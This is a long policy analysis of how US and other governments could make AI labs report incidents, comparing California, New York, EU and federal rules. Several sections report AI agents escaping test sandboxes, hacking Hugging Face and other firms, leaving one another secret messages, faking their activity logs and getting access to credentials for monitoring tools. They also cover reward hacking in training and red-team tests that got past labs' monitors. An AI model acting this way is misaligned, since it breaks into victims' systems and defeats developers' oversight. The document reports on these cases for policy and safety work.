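According to Newsroom America, a recent presidential memorandum makes federal funding for life-science research conditional on buying synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must check their customers and report suspicious orders to the authorities. The government could copy this by letting agencies and grant holders use models only from labs that have joined the early-warning protocol. The rule would then cover spending by universities and research institutes as well as the government's own.

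The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Eastland writes that the commission threatened legal action over product safety within days of the accord. A lab that publicly promised to report incidents and then hid one could face a deception case. The commission can also order companies to file special reports, as it did in September 2025 with seven companies that offer AI companions. Under federal paperwork rules, an agency generally needs White House clearance before asking the same questions of ten or more companies. Only six companies signed the accord, so Andrew Ferguson could question all of them without that clearance. These orders can help the commission investigate past incidents, but they are poorly suited to early warnings because a company usually has weeks to answer.

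On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use AI. According to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026), officials highlighted limiting agents' authority, monitoring their effects in real time and welcoming independent tests. The article doesn't mention reporting incidents to the government. It names Stephen Weiss as co-chair of the task force that helped issue the guidance. He isn't among the Super Intelligence Force's known leaders, so the task force is probably a separate body within the department.

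Prosecutors would struggle to charge a lab whose AI agent broke into a computer system without being told to, because the main federal hacking law requires intent. A cover-up is easier to prosecute. Uber hid a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's security. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states, and a jury convicted its former security chief of obstruction.

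A new law would be the clearest basis for a duty to report. On 29 September, the day of the accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for mandatory safety reviews. Even if it had passed, the bill might not have required early warnings, because a safety review isn't an incident report. Democrats plan many more AI bills when they take control of Congress, but they would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

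| Power | Who would use it | Could it require early warnings? | What refusal could cost a lab | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | The president | Probably, through a new order | A fine of up to $10,000, or up to a year in prison for the person responsible | Labs could argue that it doesn't cover incidents |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Indirectly, as a condition of a licence | Foreign business, and foreign employees' access to technology | It would also hurt America's lead in AI |
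| Procurement | Each agency | Yes, for labs that want the contract | Contracts, and perhaps a supply-chain label | Contracts are a small share of a large lab's revenue |
| Special reports | Federal Trade Commission | For past incidents, and perhaps for new ones | A court order and daily fines | It is slow |
| Criminal law | Justice Department | No, but it can punish lies and cover-ups | Prosecution | Prosecutors have to prove intent |
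| A new law | Congress | Yes | Whatever Congress decides | Congress hasn't passed one |

### When silence pays

Suppose that a lab has discovered an incident that nobody outside knows about, and that it cares only about its own costs. It can report the incident at a cost of *r*, which includes legal fees, bad publicity and any punishment. Or it can stay silent and take a chance, *q*, that the incident comes out anyway, in which case it pays a larger cost, *s*. The lab gains by reporting when

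*r* < *q* × *s*

In an invented example, reporting costs a lab $10 million. If the lab stays silent, it has a 20% chance of being discovered, which would cost it $40 million. Silence therefore costs $8 million on average (0.2 × $40 million), which is less than the cost of reporting, so the lab keeps quiet. A safe harbour that halved the cost of reporting to $5 million would reverse this, though any reduction of more than $2 million would be enough.

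| Change | *r* | *q* | *s* | *q* × *s* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Silence |
| A safe harbour halves the cost of reporting | 5 | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Reporting |
| Auditors make discovery more likely | 10 | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Reporting |
| A penalty of 20 for hiding an incident | 10 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Reporting |
| A penalty of 20 for the incident, reported or not | 30 | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | Silence |

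The last row shows how a tough policy can discourage reporting. A penalty for having the incident adds the full 20 to a lab's expected loss if it reports, because it is certain to incur the penalty, but only 4 if it stays silent, because the chance is then one in five. If the government wants more reports, it should punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Michael's threat would help if he aimed it clearly at labs that hide incidents, but a general threat against labs that don't "cooperate" may also frighten those that are thinking of coming forward.

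Nobody knows the real value of *q*, because incidents that stay hidden don't appear in anyone's count. Reuters notes that companies disclosed some of this year's breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the public has learned of others from companies that AI agents had breached, from government evaluators and from the labs themselves. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed when Anthropic contacted them. For a small incident, the chance of discovery could be well below 0.2.

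The accord's auditors could raise the chance that a concealed incident is discovered if they get to see incident records, and so could protection for employees who speak up. Neither would help with incidents the lab hasn't found. A lab that fears penalties may also decide not to look very hard for incidents, which the inequality doesn't account for.

Anthropic has more reason than most labs to worry about *r*. In a securities filing in late October, it warned investors that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted by particular governmental bodies", according to Rahman. The actions it listed were investigations, enforcement, licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff. The company linked this risk to its engagement with policymakers and its public statements on AI, not to its incident reports. But the agencies that might target it could also receive its warnings,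 and a report of a serious failure would give them a publicly defensible reason to act against it.

Still, Anthropic reported its October incidents to the Force before the Force made any public threat. It has built its reputation on safety, so hiding an incident might hurt it more than it would hurt a competitor. It was also about to offer shares to the public, and investors can sue a company that leaves an important fact out of its offering documents. A private lab with no such plans would have less reason to report.

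The labs' interests also differ from the public's. If a warning would save a hospital $100 million and cost the lab $10 million, it is worth sending, but the lab would pay the cost and receive none of the savings. This is the main argument for making reporting compulsory, even if most labs mean well.

### Leniency in aviation

American aviation has used a safe harbour for 50 years. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew misread the approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for telling other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

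Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent confidential reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names and shares the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can still record a violation it learns of some other way, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and a pilot with another recorded violation in the previous five years can't use it.

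NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. People will report their own mistakes in large numbers if they trust the recipient. However, the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because some people report everything and others report nothing. NASA also can't check most reports independently.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because most of these reports come from individuals, whereas Michael wants companies to report. Reporting protects a pilot's licence but may put a lab engineer's job at risk. A similar scheme for individual lab employees would be worth having alongside the labs' own reports.

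The FAA's scheme for companies is a closer match. An airline that discovers it has broken a rule can avoid a fine if it tells the agency promptly, before the agency finds out, and then stops the violation and fixes the cause. The scheme failed badly at least once. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft, but kept flying them for several more days. The rules required an immediate fix, but an FAA supervisor let the flights continue. Some of the aircraft had cracks. Southwest eventually paid a $7.5 million penalty.

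### Leniency for cyber threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their own networks and share information about cyber threats with the government or with one another. Without it, some of that monitoring could break wiretapping or surveillance rules. The law also limits how regulators can use the shared information and exempts it from public-records requests. Constantin writes that if the law lapses, lawyers will be able to block the sharing of threat data.

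EconoTimes reported that the law was due to lapse on 11 December 2026, five days after the latest searches. It lapsed once before, for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. Michael would be unwise to build the early-warning protocol on it unless Congress extends it for longer.

The law also covers only part of what the Force wants to know. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", such as a software flaw or a method of getting past a security control. That could include a lab's description of how an agent broke into a company, but a false murder tip or a discovery about biological weapons would be much harder to fit in. The protection applies only to sharing the information, so a victim could still sue the lab over the break-in itself.

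Legal protection hasn't guaranteed a steady supply of information either. Under the law, the government runs an automated system for exchanging threat indicators. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of indicators shared through it fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor stopped sending them. The liability protection was the same in both years. Companies and agencies also need to trust the system and get something useful back from it.

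### Does a safe harbour excuse negligence?

The obvious objection to a safe harbour is that a careless lab could let its agents break into other companies and escape punishment by reporting it afterwards. The labs with the most incidents to report could then benefit most. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, makes a broader version of this argument in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She writes that AI companies warn of catastrophic risks from their own products while asking for immunity from laws against collusion and for protection from state laws. She argues that these requests all separate AI regulation from ordinary law. She wasn't writing about incident reports, but a safe harbour would add another exemption to those the industry already wants.

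Supporters can reply that the government can't punish negligence it never hears about. If a lab would otherwise have stayed silent, the government gives up a fine it was unlikely to collect and gets a chance to protect the next victim. This is a good reply for incidents that would have stayed secret, but it's weaker for incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the victim had already gone to law enforcement and a lab might report only because it expected to be caught. The FAA deals with this by requiring an airline to come forward before the agency finds out.

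A second reply is that the protection can be narrow. It could waive fines the first time a lab promptly reports an unintended incident, but leave the lab liable for deliberate acts, false statements and repeated failures of the same kind. Given the Southwest case, it would also make sense for someone other than the official who receives the report to check that the lab has fixed the problem.

Victims should keep their right to sue. A payroll company or hospital whose records an agent has read didn't agree to any deal between the lab and the government, and it may have losses to recover. This would leave *r* higher than labs would like. But if the lab has to tell the victim anyway, also telling the government adds little to the risk of a lawsuit, provided the government keeps the report confidential.

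## What do existing laws already require labs to report?

Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that one of its AI agents has escaped. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring incident reports. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 and New York's takes effect a year later, but both apply mainly to disasters. The EU's law covers companies that offer powerful models in the EU.

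### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It doesn't cover models trained with less computing, even if they are just as capable. Companies may report incidents involving those models but don't have to.

A lab must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

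- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

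A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evade its developer's or user's control.

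Under the first item on the list, if a foreign government copied a lab's best model and nobody got hurt, the lab wouldn't have to report the theft to California. The bill's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that damage property, but the reporting duty doesn't.

A lab must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the lab has only 24 hours, but it can report to any suitable authority, such as the police. Cal OES might therefore hear about the most urgent cases second-hand.

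The lab must report only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It can amend the report later. It doesn't have to say whether the problem is still going on, which is probably the first thing an emergency official would want to know.

Members of the public can also file reports, through the portal linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. A victim or an independent researcher could report an incident there without asking the lab, which the Force's plan doesn't seem to allow.

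Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but the state can pass them to the federal government. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals, which may show whether labs have filed anything.

Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A summary could include a finding that an unreleased model helps people make biological weapons, which the Force's list may not cover.

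The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier lab must report but faces no fine under the act if it doesn't. For a large lab, the fine is tiny. Based on the revenue figure Rahman reported, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

### New York's RAISE Act

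New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* closely follow California's, with the same computing threshold and four kinds of critical safety incident. The act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, which presumably includes every major chatbot.

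New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly labs must report. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) gives a lab 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the lab determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A lab therefore can't gain time by leaving its investigation open. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

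Anthropic's visa applications wouldn't have qualified as critical safety incidents, but they show how much the shorter deadline could change. The company told the State Department about them 8 to 17 days after discovering them, which might have met a 15-day deadline but would have missed a 72-hour one.

Reports go to the Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), within the state's Department of Financial Services, and are exempt from public-records requests. DIGIT has already opened registration for large developers (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Each developer must register by 1 January and name three people officials can contact. This small requirement solves a problem the Force still has, since nobody has announced who at each lab would answer the government's calls.

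Large developers also pay the office's running costs. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The current attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

Searches up to 6 December 2026 found no text of an adopted regulation under the act, but DIGIT has broad power to write one. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law, lets it consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could arguably use this to ask for reports of near-misses without going back to the legislature, although a lab might challenge such a large extension in court.

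Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. Fischer and Presta write that it also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" must report incidents. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the European law covers more models.

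These companies must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
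- serious harm to property or the environment

There is no minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion. One death is enough.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, adds deadlines for the first report. A company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

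Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the act.

Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest labs, the maximum fine could be hundreds of times California's.

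### CIRCIA, the federal rule that hasn't started

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, organisations that provide essential services will have to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 but missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it. Mascellino's 2026 article on CISA's new reporting form still describes the mandate as pending.

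Information technology is a listed critical infrastructure sector, though AI is not. The proposed rule would require reports from most organisations in a listed sector that are larger than a small business, and from many suppliers of technology to the federal government. It would probably cover the biggest labs on one of these grounds, unless CISA narrows the final rule.

CIRCIA would still miss much of what the Force wants to know, because it would require organisations to report only the incidents they suffer themselves. A lab would have to report a serious theft of its model weights, even if nobody was injured. If the lab's agent broke into another company, that company would have to report the break-in, provided it was covered by CIRCIA. Nobody would have to report a false police tip or a new jailbreak under CIRCIA.

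The act gives companies more protection than the Force has offered so far. It exempts reports from public-records requests and prevents regulators from basing a penalty solely on what a company reported. It sets no fixed fine for failing to report, but CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena if the company doesn't answer, and then ask the Justice Department to enforce it in court.

### The rules side by side

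A blank in the last row means officials haven't said anything specific about that part of the protocol. In October, the Force's leaders demanded immediate reports, but nobody has confirmed "immediately" as the protocol's deadline.

| Rule | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident, usually involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; any suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
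| RAISE Act (New York), from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with a link to New York | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | DIGIT; any suitable authority for imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice, since 2 August 2025 | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
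| CIRCIA (federal), awaiting a final rule | Critical infrastructure organisations, probably including large labs | Substantial cyber incident that the organisation suffers | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | CISA | Exempt from public-records requests | No fixed fine; subpoena and court action |
| The Force's plan | AI labs | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and "other issues" | | | | |

### One break-in under two laws

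OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the California and EU reporting duties already applied, and the two laws led to different results.

In California, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

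The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody died or was injured, and there is no sign of damage anywhere near $1 billion. On those facts, what the agents did was not one of the first three kinds of critical safety incident.

It is less clear whether OpenAI's incident fits the fourth kind, where a model deceives its developer. California's law excludes tests designed to bring out deception, but OpenAI designed this one to measure how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

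According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks a lot like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring. California would still have had to decide whether this conduct demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which reasonable officials could dispute. Snow had also given his answer before METR's report came out in late August. His conclusion may well be right, but it is less obvious than it sounded at the hearing.

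GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The break-in doesn't clearly fit any of the act's four outcomes either, so the act alone may not have required the notification. The code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, covers the break-in much more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and names cyberattacks as an example. If the five days began on 20 July, when the company connected the break-in to its agents, the first report was due by 25 July.

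The Commission has also published guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it isn't binding. If OpenAI had wanted to stay silent, it could also have argued that the act generally doesn't apply to testing a model before it goes on the market, since at least one of the models involved was unreleased. The Commission could reply that the agents had left the test and attacked a real company.

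Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, so any penalty might have to be based on what OpenAI did or failed to disclose afterwards.

The difference therefore came mostly from how the two rules are worded. California's definition depends on deaths, injuries or enormous losses, while the European code names cyberattacks. If Michael wants to hear about the next incident like the Hugging Face one, his plan should name cyberattacks too.

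### How California is carrying out its law

It is hard to tell whether SB 53 is working, because a lack of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened or that labs aren't reporting. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". She also said that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report.

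The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published a long study of SB 53 in November. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get ways to check their claims. The law's main purpose is to produce evidence for later policy, since acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed.

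The study finds that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. It also lists several design choices that will shape the system for years, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should triage incident reports. This is sobering for the Force because California still has to work out how to sort the reports, even with a statute, a portal and almost a year of practice. Michael has at most 120 days if he wants to finish alongside the risk study.

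The study also finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models. Without it, Cal OES can do little to check a lab's account of an incident. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined Cal OES, so some of the study's advice may reach the people running the portal.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI had opposed that bill, but since the break-in its leaders have called for SB 53 to be stronger.

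### What a federal protocol could add

The biggest gain would come from a lower threshold for reporting. A lab can lose its model weights, discover a jailbreak that works on every major model, or find its agents inside another company's servers, and in most cases it won't have to report this to either state. The Force's list includes all three. GovAI wants reporting rules to explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would make sense for the federal protocol too.

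A federal protocol could also be faster. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for three days, so even a report that met New York's deadline could arrive after a similar break-in was over. A known contact would help too. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

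A third advantage of federal reporting is classified handling, which would let officials combine a lab's report with secret US intelligence about a thief. The state systems are confidential, but few people in the state offices are likely to have the clearances to discuss that intelligence.

State reporting thresholds are so high that the Force's plan would duplicate little state reporting at first. None of this year's known incidents would clearly have required reports to both the Force and a state. But from January, a lab whose agent caused a catastrophe, such as endangering hospital patients across the country, might have to notify California, New York, Illinois and the Force within days, and the EU too if the harm reached Europe. Filing four or five reports would be a poor use of its engineers' time during an emergency.

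California and New York can each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules if its reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent and it is intended to address catastrophic risk. A lab can then follow the federal standard instead, after telling the state that it intends to. New York also requires the lab to send the state copies of its federal reports when it submits them.

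The phrase "guidance document" could matter a great deal to Michael, because it means even a voluntary protocol might qualify. Once a lab opts to follow a designated federal standard, failing to meet it violates state law. California and New York could therefore penalize such a lab for breaking a protocol that has no penalties of its own, at least for critical safety incidents. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA probably wouldn't qualify, because its public summaries contain no deadline. A secret protocol would also be awkward, because a state would have to adopt a public regulation that refers to a text the public couldn't read.

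States could also share reports with one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as the secure channel. If the Force joined such an arrangement, a lab might need to report only once.

### Could Washington override the states?

Congress can override a state law, and so can a federal agency that Congress has given the power to do so, but a voluntary protocol or an executive order alone can't. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

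The Trump administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws for a year. In December 2025, Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard could directly replace SB 53's reporting rules, but states would almost certainly argue in court that Congress never gave a communications regulator that power.

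Congress has been reluctant to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Trump's order hasn't deterred the states. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and the state was still preparing to enforce the act in November 2026.

California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. The Pentagon could write a contract under which a lab reports incidents involving a military model only to the federal government, and the lab could argue that it didn't have to tell Cal OES. Such a clause might be justified for a secret weapons project. But if agencies put it in ordinary contracts, California could lose reports without Congress or a court considering whether it should.

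## Would the warnings come in time, and would anyone act on them?

Any government's deadline can speed up a report only after the lab has noticed the incident. In this year's measured cases, detecting incidents took longer than reporting them, so many warnings would arrive after the damage, however quickly labs sent them.

Some warnings could still arrive in time. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises Hugging Face's own analysis, which found that OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions there over two and a half days. That is nearly five actions a minute, but a phone call from OpenAI on the first morning could still have prevented most of them. Nobody at OpenAI could have made that call, though. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the company didn't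 know its agents were attacking anyone.

### How well labs notice misbehaviour

Some of the best outside evidence about the labs' monitoring comes from people who tried to get past it. In work METR published in March, one of its staff spent three weeks looking for ways past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. In October METR published a similar test of OpenAI's system, carried out by a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both tests found several new weaknesses. They don't measure how often agents have evaded the monitoring in practice, but if one or two people can find several weaknesses, a capable model could probably find some too.

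Anthropic's fourth break-in went unnoticed for a more ordinary reason. The company had left a set of test sessions out of its July review, according to *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Even a perfect monitor can't detect incidents in transcripts it doesn't receive.

Agents may also hide what they did. Investigators found that roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in and often tried to cover their tracks, KSL reports. OpenAI's agents got into the company's own systems too and could read 956 stored secrets. Axios notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that can tamper with monitoring can delay its own discovery. METR argued in October that labs should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure.

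Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy, told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that labs locked down their systems quickly after the summer's break-ins, but that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do. The problem may be getting worse, since Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

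### Independent investigations

GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. Its proposal would also specify the data that labs must preserve, and have someone check that a lab has carried out its plan to fix the failure. This check would address a concern the Force's leaders have already raised. They told companies that they wouldn't tolerate "inadequate corrective action", according to Stan, but they haven't said who would judge whether a correction was adequate.

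The main argument for involving outsiders is that a company can decide how much of its own failure to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune. That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out the warning signs in May and June, the server takeover of 5 July and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems on 19 July. OpenAI covered the longer period in its own report. The outsiders could therefore examine what the agents did, but had no mandate to investigate why staff hadn't stopped them sooner, which is probably what a government designing a warning system most needs to know.

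Anthropic has promised to show METR's investigators transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with them, KSL reports. This is a better arrangement, but it still depends on the company's consent.

A thorough investigation also needs more than logs. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour behind it, because models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment in unintended ways, Axios reports. An investigator who saw only the attack logs would have missed this.

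An obvious objection to investigations is that they are slow. METR accepts that a full one could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, to establish the basic facts. Similarly, the US National Transportation Safety Board usually publishes a preliminary report about a month after a serious air accident and the final one a year or two later. An investigation won't speed up the first warning, but it may help a lab detect the next incident sooner.

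It's less clear who would investigate. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents.

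The US government had a similar board for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, run jointly by officials and outside experts. In 2024 it published a critical report on a Chinese intrusion at Microsoft. It couldn't compel anyone to testify, and in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of phone companies. An AI board that exists only by executive order could end the same way, so ideally Congress would create it by statute.

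### Auditors inside the labs

An auditor who already works inside a lab might notice a problem earlier than investigators, who arrive after something has gone wrong. In September, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* proposed embedded auditors. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, so the idea has support at the companies the auditors would watch. Chan and Manning are also authors.

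The paper is mainly about AI systems taking over AI research, which could speed up progress enormously. Labs would have to report how far this has gone and whether they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. By August, AI systems were doing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. As that share grows, people see less of the work, so an engineer is less likely to come across a problem by chance and raise an early warning.

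Unlike the accord's outside auditors, an auditor who was at the lab every day could ask why a test had stopped, or hear about an odd alert at lunch. If that auditor could also call the government directly, the lab's executives would no longer control whether a warning went out.

One objection is that an auditor who spends years with the same colleagues may start to make excuses for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, limits how long they stay at one site for this reason. Another is that qualified people are scarce, and the labs can pay them far more than a government or a non-profit can. A third is that each auditor is another person with access to secrets that foreign spies want. Even METR disclosed two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems.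 METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

None of this seems a good enough reason to reject the idea, but it would take time to carry out, and Michael couldn't staff six companies with trustworthy auditors by February.

### Victims, researchers and whistleblowers

A reporting line for outsiders would be much quicker to set up. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes systems that take reports from companies, users, victims and anyone else who knows of an incident. CSET's 2024 proposal also included reports from the public, alongside mandatory and voluntary reports from companies.

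This year's cases support them. Hugging Face noticed its attacker before OpenAI did. According to KSL, OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites until Reuters reported the incident. With a number to call, the wiki's owners might have told Washington about the hijacking before the lab or a news agency did.

Officials would receive many mistaken reports, though, because most victims can't tell an AI agent from a human hacker or ordinary spam. Even a victim who can tell may not know which company to blame. GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it. That should help when an agent leaves its identifying information intact, but an agent trying to avoid being traced may remove or fake it.

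Employees usually know more than victims. Wasinger and Yang want whistleblowers to be strongly protected from retaliation and to receive larger rewards for exposing more severe risks. They cite a bipartisan Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and California's SB 53 as groundwork.

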